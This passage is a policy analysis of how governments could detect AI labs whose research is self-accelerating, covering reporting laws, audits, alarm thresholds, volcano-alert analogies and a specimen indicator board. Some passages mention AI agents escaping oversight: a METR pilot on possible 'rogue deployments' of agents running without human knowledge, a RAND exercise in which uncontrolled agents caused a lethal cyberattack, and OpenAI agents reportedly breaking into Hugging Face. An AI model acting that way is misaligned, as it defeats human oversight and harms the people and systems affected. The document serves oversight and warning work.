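METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), written for the US government's AI Action Plan, comes closer to what a warning system needs. METR advised the government to measure how far AI had automated research at the leading developers, for example by asking for the ratio of computing to labour in their research spending. It also proposed adding questions to national business surveys. This would be cheap, but statistical agencies generally can't publish figures that identify one company, and a national total would hide changes at a handful of labs. Direct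 reports from the labs would be more useful, but METR only suggested requesting them, and set no deadline or means of checking them.

Apollo Research's 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommended that companies share information about the models they use but have not released with selected government bodies, control what those models can access, and plan with governments for emergencies. Reporting would then start with internal use, covering the period that SB 53's release reports miss. Officials could still lack a measure of how much each internal model was speeding up research.

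Of these ideas, regular reporting of figures on automation and progress fits the problem best. Companies would have to report whether or not anyone had judged an acceleration dangerous, so they couldn't delay by arguing that it wasn't. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, concluded in 2026 that there was empirical support for rapid progress towards automated research, but that people understood much less about how far automation would speed up capabilities. That uncertainty is a reason to collect the figures early.

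### Who would see what

A company will share more information with a few people who must keep it secret than it will publish. Tiered disclosure therefore gives each audience as much information as it can safely hold. SB 53 already has two tiers, since companies publish their frameworks and send their internal-use summaries in confidence. The FRONTIER Act would add auditors and verifiers as a third tier. The contents suggested here go beyond what either requires.

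| Tier | What it could receive | How to protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The acceleration factor, with the measurements and earlier period behind it; when staff first used each released model | Publish ratios and dates, without methods |
| Regulator | Quarterly figures on training efficiency, scores of unreleased models, the split of computing power, and AI's share of research work | Few readers; no public-records requests |
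| Cleared auditor | Training logs, computing records, internal analyses and staff interviews | Review on company premises, with no copies |

The auditor would check the regulator's figures against the logs, and the regulator would check the public ratio against those figures. Someone who read that a lab's acceleration factor was 1.9 would know that people outside the company had seen the evidence, even without seeing it themselves. The auditor should also be free to publish a dissent.

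Auditors can report alarming findings without revealing companies' secrets. In its spring 2026 pilot, METR used confidential information from four companies to conclude that AI agents inside them plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

### Objections to compulsory reporting

A competitor could use training efficiency figures to decide which lab to copy, and a government database with figures from every lab would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence. Tiered disclosure reduces the first risk more than the second. The most sensitive records could stay at the company. The FRONTIER Act would allow this by letting developers require auditors to work on site and restrict their note-taking. But the bill would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and internal-use summaries.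 If all 50 did, foreign intelligence would have 50 more offices to target. The summaries should therefore include results but not the methods behind them.

**Under SB 53, companies needn't report what they don't measure.** This is a weakness, because a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The FRONTIER Act is worded slightly better. It requires a summary of "an assessment" every three months, which arguably means the company must carry one out. The surer remedy is to specify what companies must measure, just as tax law requires them to keep accounts. Labs would find it hard to stop measuring training efficiency or allocating chips, since they need to do both to run the business. They could more easily drop staff surveys and studies of how much AI contributes to their research, so a law should name these.

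**Regulators lack the expertise to interpret the data.** California's reports go to an emergency office, and New York's will go to a financial regulator. The federal bill might not fix this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for the government's existing AI centre and let it pay technical experts above the normal scale. The July bill gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary and contains neither provision. Licensed verifiers could supply the missing expertise, and few people would be needed, since METR studied Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half people. However, the company would choose and pay its verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to please it. The bill's rules on conflicts of interest help, but the government would still need a few experts of its own to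 recognise a bad report.

**The numbers aren't comparable across labs.** One lab may credit AI with a task if AI wrote the code, while another counts only tasks that AI completed from a general instruction. For the same work, the first might report that AI did 60% of tasks and the second 26%. This is a smaller problem for detecting acceleration, which mainly requires comparing a lab with its own past. A lab that changes its definition should report both versions for a few quarters, so that nobody mistakes the change for a speedup or uses it to hide one. A government that wants to rank labs would need common standards, and METR proposed in 2025 that the US standards agency develop them for capability tests, including tests of automated AI research.

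### Checking the reports

Computing records are a good place to start because they have to add up. If a lab has 500,000 chips, the hours it reports for training, experiments, customers and idle time must total 12 million chip-hours a day. If the lab rents its chips, the cloud company has separate records of how many it supplied.

The total doesn't show whether the lab labelled the work honestly. To check, an auditor could draw random jobs from the logs and ask to see the code and results. If the lab had mislabelled 5% of its jobs, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it had mislabelled 1%, the auditor would need to sample about 300 for the same chance. This works only if the logs are complete and the auditor can recognise a mislabelled job, so the auditor needs technical skill as well as access.

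An auditor could also test an efficiency claim directly. The lab would train two small models under supervision, one with last year's methods and one with this year's, and the auditor would compare how much computing power each needed to reach the same score. Some improvements show up mainly in large training runs, so a small test could understate the gain.

Interviews can reveal what the logs don't record, such as who chose an experiment. The auditor should choose whom to interview, speak to them without managers present, and ask for facts. METR's 2025 trial showed how badly developers can judge their own speed, but a researcher is unlikely to be wrong about which model she used last week or when she last wrote code by hand.

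Whistleblowers matter most when a company has falsified its records. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these protections cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. They probably don't cover an engineer who works on training efficiency, who would be among the first to notice an acceleration.

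That engineer can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report lawbreaking. But a lab that doesn't disclose that its research pace has doubled is probably breaking no law, so the engineer may have no violation to report. If the law required labs to report accurate figures on research pace, a false figure would be a violation, and any employee who knew about it could report it with legal protection.

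## Setting alarm levels and tying them to action

Accurate reports from a lab achieve little until an official decides what they mean together and acts. Officials who wait for the signs to appear before discussing their options have less time to act and may overreact. According to an article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the Trump administration had no plan for Claude Mythos Preview, and some of its members then suggested highly restrictive licensing for new models. It is better to agree beforehand how signs combine into an alarm level and who must do what at each level.

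### Three ways to combine signs

Under the simplest rule, an official raises the alarm as soon as any one indicator appears. The World Health Organization uses this rule for smallpox, requiring countries to report even a single case. This works because a confirmed case of smallpox, unlike most signs of self-accelerating research, has no harmless explanation.

A second rule is to count indicators and raise the alarm once enough have appeared. Suppose a board has nine independent indicators. In a given year, each has a 50% chance of appearing at a lab where AI has doubled the pace of research and a 20% chance at an ordinary lab.

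| Signs needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm at an accelerating lab | Chance of a false alarm at an ordinary lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 99.8% | 87% |
| 4 of 9 | 75% | 9% |
| 6 of 9 | 25% | 0.3% |

Raising the alarm at any single sign catches nearly every real case but gives constant false alarms, while requiring many signs misses most real cases. Counting signs also treats them all as equally strong. Three weak signs with likelihood ratios of 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1 raise a 10% probability to only 16%, whereas one sign with a ratio of 6 raises it to 40%. A rule that requires three signs would raise the alarm at 16% but not at 40%.

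The third rule is to multiply the likelihood ratios and act on the resulting probability. This gives strong signs more weight, but the ratios are educated guesses, and analysts who overlook a common cause behind several signs will become too confident. Officials may also struggle to see why 31% calls for an inspection and 29% doesn't. A sensible compromise is to set the alarm level by probability but let the rare sign with almost no innocent explanation trigger the alarm on its own.

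In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed rules for reporting AI incidents and tested them on ten cases. They found that judging events one at a time misses harm that builds up. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images of people without their consent every hour. One image might rate 2 or 3 on the researchers' five-point severity scale, but millions together rated 4 or 5. The rules caught this case because they grouped incidents with a common cause.

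Some harms also have no clear beginning. Gradual psychological harm to chatbot users, for example, would either trigger such rules permanently or never trigger them. Gomez and colleagues suggest acting on an abnormal change in the rate of harm instead. That approach suits AI research too, because labs improve their models all the time and an acceleration may not start with any single event. Gomez and colleagues tested their rules on cases they had selected, so their results are better evidence of how reporting rules fail than of how well their own would work.

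### How sure an official needs to be

The right threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that AI has doubled a lab's pace, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of a missed warning. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if the pace hasn't doubled. Waiting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

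p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose a government can order a lab to pause its largest training run. A needless pause would cost $6 billion, and failing to pause when the pace of AI research had doubled would cost $4 billion. The government should pause the run if the probability that the pace has doubled is above 6 ÷ (6 + 4), or 60%.

These figures are invented, and M is especially hard to estimate. Someone who puts it at $600 billion would want a pause at a probability of just 1%. M should include only the harm that the pause would prevent. A doubled pace is not itself a catastrophe, and pausing one lab may prevent little if its competitors carry on. Officials should debate the value of M before an alarm, because their estimate may affect the decision more than any indicator.

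### Cheap steps first

A government that isn't sure enough to pause a lab can pay for better information. At a probability of 30%, doing nothing has an expected cost of $1.2 billion in this example. Suppose an inspection costs $30 million and gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the government pauses the run only if the inspectors find a doubling. The chance of a needless pause is then 14% and the chance of a missed warning is 6%, with a combined expected cost of $1.08 billion. The inspection reduces the expected cost by $120 million, four times its price.

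On these assumptions, inspecting is better than doing nothing once the probability reaches about 28%. Demanding data is worthwhile from about 14%, because a worrying answer would justify an inspection. This assumes that the demand costs $2 million and gives the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the inspectors' errors.

If the government has time to inspect before deciding whether to pause the run, inspecting first is the better choice until the probability reaches about 85%. It should pause at 60% only if it can't wait for the inspectors. A government with little lead time therefore has to take disruptive steps on weaker evidence.

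Other early steps take even less effort. Analysts can collect more public information at any alarm level, and a legislative committee can hold a hearing. At a House hearing in 2025, Representative Nathaniel Moran said that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development. Zvi Mowshowitz praised some of the questions in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, but thought that Anthropic's witness, Jack Clark, held back important information. A hearing can show that legislators are paying attention, but it is a poor way to obtain a lab's measurements.

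### How volcano alerts work

Volcanologists also have to turn ambiguous measurements into public warnings. The US Geological Survey has used one national scale since 2006, which USGS's *U.S. Geological Survey’s Alert Notification System for Volcanic Activity* (2006) explains:

- **Normal:** the volcano is in its usual state between eruptions.
- **Advisory:** at least one measurement is outside the usual range.
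- **Watch:** unrest is growing and an eruption is more likely, or a minor eruption is under way.
- **Warning:** a hazardous eruption is imminent, under way or suspected.

The definitions also include criteria for lowering an alert. Pilots get a separate colour code, because lava can threaten a town without endangering aircraft. A warning system for AI could similarly give one rating for the pace of research and another for misbehaving models.

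USGS has another category, "unassigned", for volcanoes with too few instruments to establish that they are normal. A scale for AI labs needs this category too. If a lab publishes little and gives evaluators no access, analysts shouldn't rate it normal merely because they have seen nothing unusual.

American volcano alert levels don't tell people what to do, so the observatories send details with each change. In Japan, each level has a set response. The Japan National Tourism Organization's *Japan Safe Travel* lists the instructions, from "Do not approach the crater" at level 2 to "Evacuate" at level 5. Local councils discuss beforehand which areas and measures each level will cover, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Volcanic disaster prevention information*. Hayato Komatsu of the Japan Meteorological Agency writes that this system is uncommon elsewhere and lets local governments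 react quickly even to a sudden eruption.

Well-defined levels don't guarantee timely warnings, however. Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, compared alerts with 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013:

| What happened to the alert level | Share of eruptions |
|---|---|
| It never rose | 39% |
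| It rose only after the eruption began | 39% |
| It rose beforehand, but not far enough | 14% |
| It rose far enough in time | 5% |
| It rose, then fell again before the eruption | 3% |

A third of all alerts were not followed by an eruption. Winson and colleagues consider these alerts appropriate because the volcanoes were restless. Counting them as successes brings the share of appropriate alerts to 55%, but including eruptions that had no alert lowers the success rate to about 38%.

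The record was better for larger eruptions, which tend to give longer and stronger warning signs, and was worst at volcanoes with few or no instruments. Volcanologists can learn from hundreds of past eruptions, but nobody has seen a lab go through a full self-accelerating loop, so a first alert scale for AI labs will probably miss a lot too.

### When alarms turn out to be false

Frequent false alarms make warnings less effective over time, according to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023). Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to salt roads before a cold night. Some used a computer aid that recommended salting 45 times, with 29 false alarms. Others used a more cautious version that recommended it 56 times, with 38 false alarms. The second group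 trusted the advice less and was less likely to follow it.

The effect was moderate, and the cautious version also gave two more correct recommendations. Giving people the probability of freezing helped, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. The public version of an AI alert should likewise give a percentage with the level.

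A high rate of false alarms can be reasonable. About 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). By the cost formula, this rate is justified if a missed tornado does at least three times as much harm as a needless warning (F). However, F should include the loss of trust from each false alarm, as Israel learned in 1973.

If a government demands data from labs whenever the estimated probability of a doubling reaches 15%, it will find no doubling in most cases. The government should announce this in advance so that the press and the labs don't treat those cases as mistakes.

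### What officials did in simulated crises

The RAND Corporation has been rehearsing AI crises with officials and analysts. By October 2025 it had run 52 two-hour exercises using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven of RAND. Players usually act as the US president's senior security advisers. They receive a briefing, discuss what to do, and then learn that the situation has changed.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario that comes close to the problem of self-accelerating research. China starts a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within 12 months, and an American company then claims to have built such a system and asks for government support. The players had to judge whether these claims were true and wanted the government to be able to assess them quickly. Their advice depended on how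 much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined human-level AI.

In another scenario, a cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players learned a week later that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report that players wanted to deter China if it had launched the attack, but wanted its help if an AI system had escaped control. The players also wanted a detailed plan written before the crisis and said the United States had not done the thinking needed to produce one.

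Officials in Europe had similar trouble. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In the scenario, criminals were using a state-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed triggers for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks. Acting against the developer meant admitting a mistake, because their government had funded it.

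Exercises like these show what people ask for under pressure, but not whether it would help. Only 17 of the 50 players in the Los Angeles scenario were current or former officials, and the others were mostly analysts. These three scenarios also opened with a dramatic event. A gradual rise in a lab's pace of research might never prompt senior officials to meet, so a warning system for it needs a fixed schedule of meetings.

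### A weekly council

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, has proposed such a schedule. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, a column published in the Oman Observer in August 2026, she called for an "AI risks council" of technical leaders from the labs and senior intelligence and security officials. The council would meet weekly to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including what intelligence agencies know about foreign developers.

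After each meeting, the council would describe the likeliest scenarios in a classified paper, with the evidence on both sides, the remaining unknowns and possible ways to reduce the risks. The paper would go to one senior White House official, who could order tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks this requires no new agency or law. At CISA she helped build a partnership in which competing technology companies shared information about threats.

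The proposal meets Grabo's requirement that a warning reach someone who can act. Its greatest weakness is that the council would start by asking what "the most dangerous plausible story" behind the signals might be. The KGB's RYaN operation showed how worst-case questions encourage alarming answers. Asking for evidence against each scenario helps, but the column doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before the official acts. Without agreed levels, the council would have to decide this again every week.

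Lab leaders know things that no outside indicator can show, but they may not want to reveal their training efficiency in front of competitors. A government official could collect those figures from each lab separately. When the leaders meet, the pace of research should also be a fixed agenda item, because a lab can double its pace without any incident or near miss.

The White House has since set up an AI task force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Clayton could be the official who receives the warnings. However, Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the group does not include CISA, whose partnership Easterly wants to build on.

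### A specimen board

An indicator board for a single lab could use the American volcano alert levels and attach a response to each one, as Japan does. The thresholds here are rounded from the results of the invented cost example, so a real government would need to set its own.

| Level | Probability that AI has doubled the lab's pace | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unassigned | Too little information | The regulator asks for what is missing |
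| Normal | Below 15% | Analysts update the board every month |
| Advisory | 15% to 30% | The regulator demands data within 30 days |
| Watch | 30% to 60% | Cleared auditors inspect the lab |
| Warning | Above 60% | A named official decides within a week whether to pause the lab's largest training run |

The board has nine indicators, with rough likelihood ratios in brackets. Each indicator has its own small response, which analysts can start without waiting for the alarm level to change.

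| Indicator | Source | Delay | Innocent explanation | Cost to fake | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab withholds its best model (2, or 3 if it withholds a second) | Announcements | Weeks to months | Safety concerns | Medium | Ask when staff first used it |
| Public models improve at least 1.5 times as fast as before, over five models (4) | Capability indexes | 6–12 months | A larger model or new training method | Medium | Ask for scores of unreleased models |
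| Staff say AI has at least doubled their output (1.3) | Published surveys | 1–3 months | People misjudge their own speed | Low | Ask for the questions and raw answers |
| AI leads at least a quarter of research (1.5) | Company reports | 1–3 months | A loose definition | Low | Ask for earlier figures on the same definition |
| The lab moves chips from customers to research (6) | Accounts, customers | 1–6 months | A chip shortage | High | Ask how it divides its chips |
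| Papers on automated research stop while others continue (2) | Publication counts | 6–12 months | Trade secrecy | Low | Ask whether the work continues |
| Junior research hiring halves while the lab grows (1.5) | Job advertisements | 3–6 months | A change of strategy | Low | Ask for staff numbers |
| Several employees give specific figures for the pace (4) | Journalists, whistleblowers | Weeks to months | A shared grievance | High for each person | Interview them in confidence |
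| The lab says it has reached its own threshold for accelerated research (5) | Risk reports, securities filings | 1–4 months | Caution | High, since it may bring obligations | Move straight to Watch |

The last indicator, a company's declaration that it has crossed its own danger line, is the only one on the board that triggers action by itself. A company has little to gain from making that declaration, and an inspection is an acceptable response even if the declaration turns out to be wrong.

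### The board in 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published its finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Suppose analysts had been using this board to track Anthropic since January, starting from a probability of 10%.

| When | What the public could see | Probability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | No indicator appears | 10% | Normal |
| April | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview and publishes its staff's estimate of a fourfold gain | 22% | Advisory |
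| June | Anthropic reports eight times as much code per engineer | 22% | Advisory |
| August | Anthropic says it doesn't plan to release Model 2 | 30% | Watch, narrowly |
| September | Anthropic discloses that Claude leads 26% of its model research | 39% | Watch |
| October | Anthropic's accounts show its computing costs | 39% | Watch |

The June figure changes nothing because it mostly repeats what the staff survey had suggested. The accounts don't show whether Anthropic had moved chips to research. Anthropic said it had met its own threshold on 10 November, five days too late to help.

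Many prominent warnings would not have affected the board. In June, an international alliance of intelligence agencies said that AI models able to launch overwhelming cyberattacks were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). In July, the think tank CNAS (2026) used the term "warning shot" for the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI company employees' statement on pacing AI development would not have counted either. All three were good reasons to worry about AI, but none of them measured any lab's pace.

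So the board would have given notice before METR did, but the useful notice was the April Advisory. An inspection triggered by Anthropic's 14 August report would have started two days after METR began its study. If the inspection had also taken eleven weeks, it would have ended on 30 October, less than a week before METR published. If officials had waited until September for a clearer result, they would have finished after METR.

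Demanding data in April could have achieved more. The first answer would probably have been inconclusive, since Anthropic's own estimates that month varied widely. But with mandatory quarterly updates, the government might have had Anthropic's private estimate of just under 2 by August, about three months before METR's finding. This assumes a legal power to demand figures on research pace, which no US agency clearly had.

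### Why the test flatters the board

Testing in hindsight makes any design look better than it is, because whoever chooses the indicators already knows which signs appeared. In January, a 30% cut-off for AI-led research would have looked as reasonable as 25%, but with the higher cut-off, the September disclosure would not have changed the alarm level.

The starting probability and the choice of indicators matter even more. An analyst who started at 2% would have reached only 11% by September and stayed at Normal throughout. The board leaves out the indicator for faster progress in public models because in November people still disagreed about whether Anthropic's public scores showed a lasting change or a single jump. Counting it would have raised the September figure from 39% to 72%, which is a Warning.

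The calculation also leaves out signs that didn't appear. If accelerating labs move chips away from customers 30% of the time and other labs do so 5% of the time, finding no evidence of such a move would lower the September figure to 32%. A few more missing signs could take it below the inspection threshold.

Anthropic is also an easy case, since it publishes a lot about itself and an evaluator had already found a doubling there. An ordinary lab that withheld two models for safety and published a flattering staff survey would also have reached 30%. METR's estimate is also an imperfect check, because its margin of error was wide.

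For a fair test, analysts would have to fix the indicators, ratios and levels now, then apply them to every leading lab. They could score the results as the US National Weather Service scores tornado warnings, with measures that include lead time, missed events, the share of events detected and the share of false alarms (Trainor, 2015). METR or another evaluator would also need to study some labs that the board rates as Normal, since otherwise nobody would find the accelerations the board had missed.
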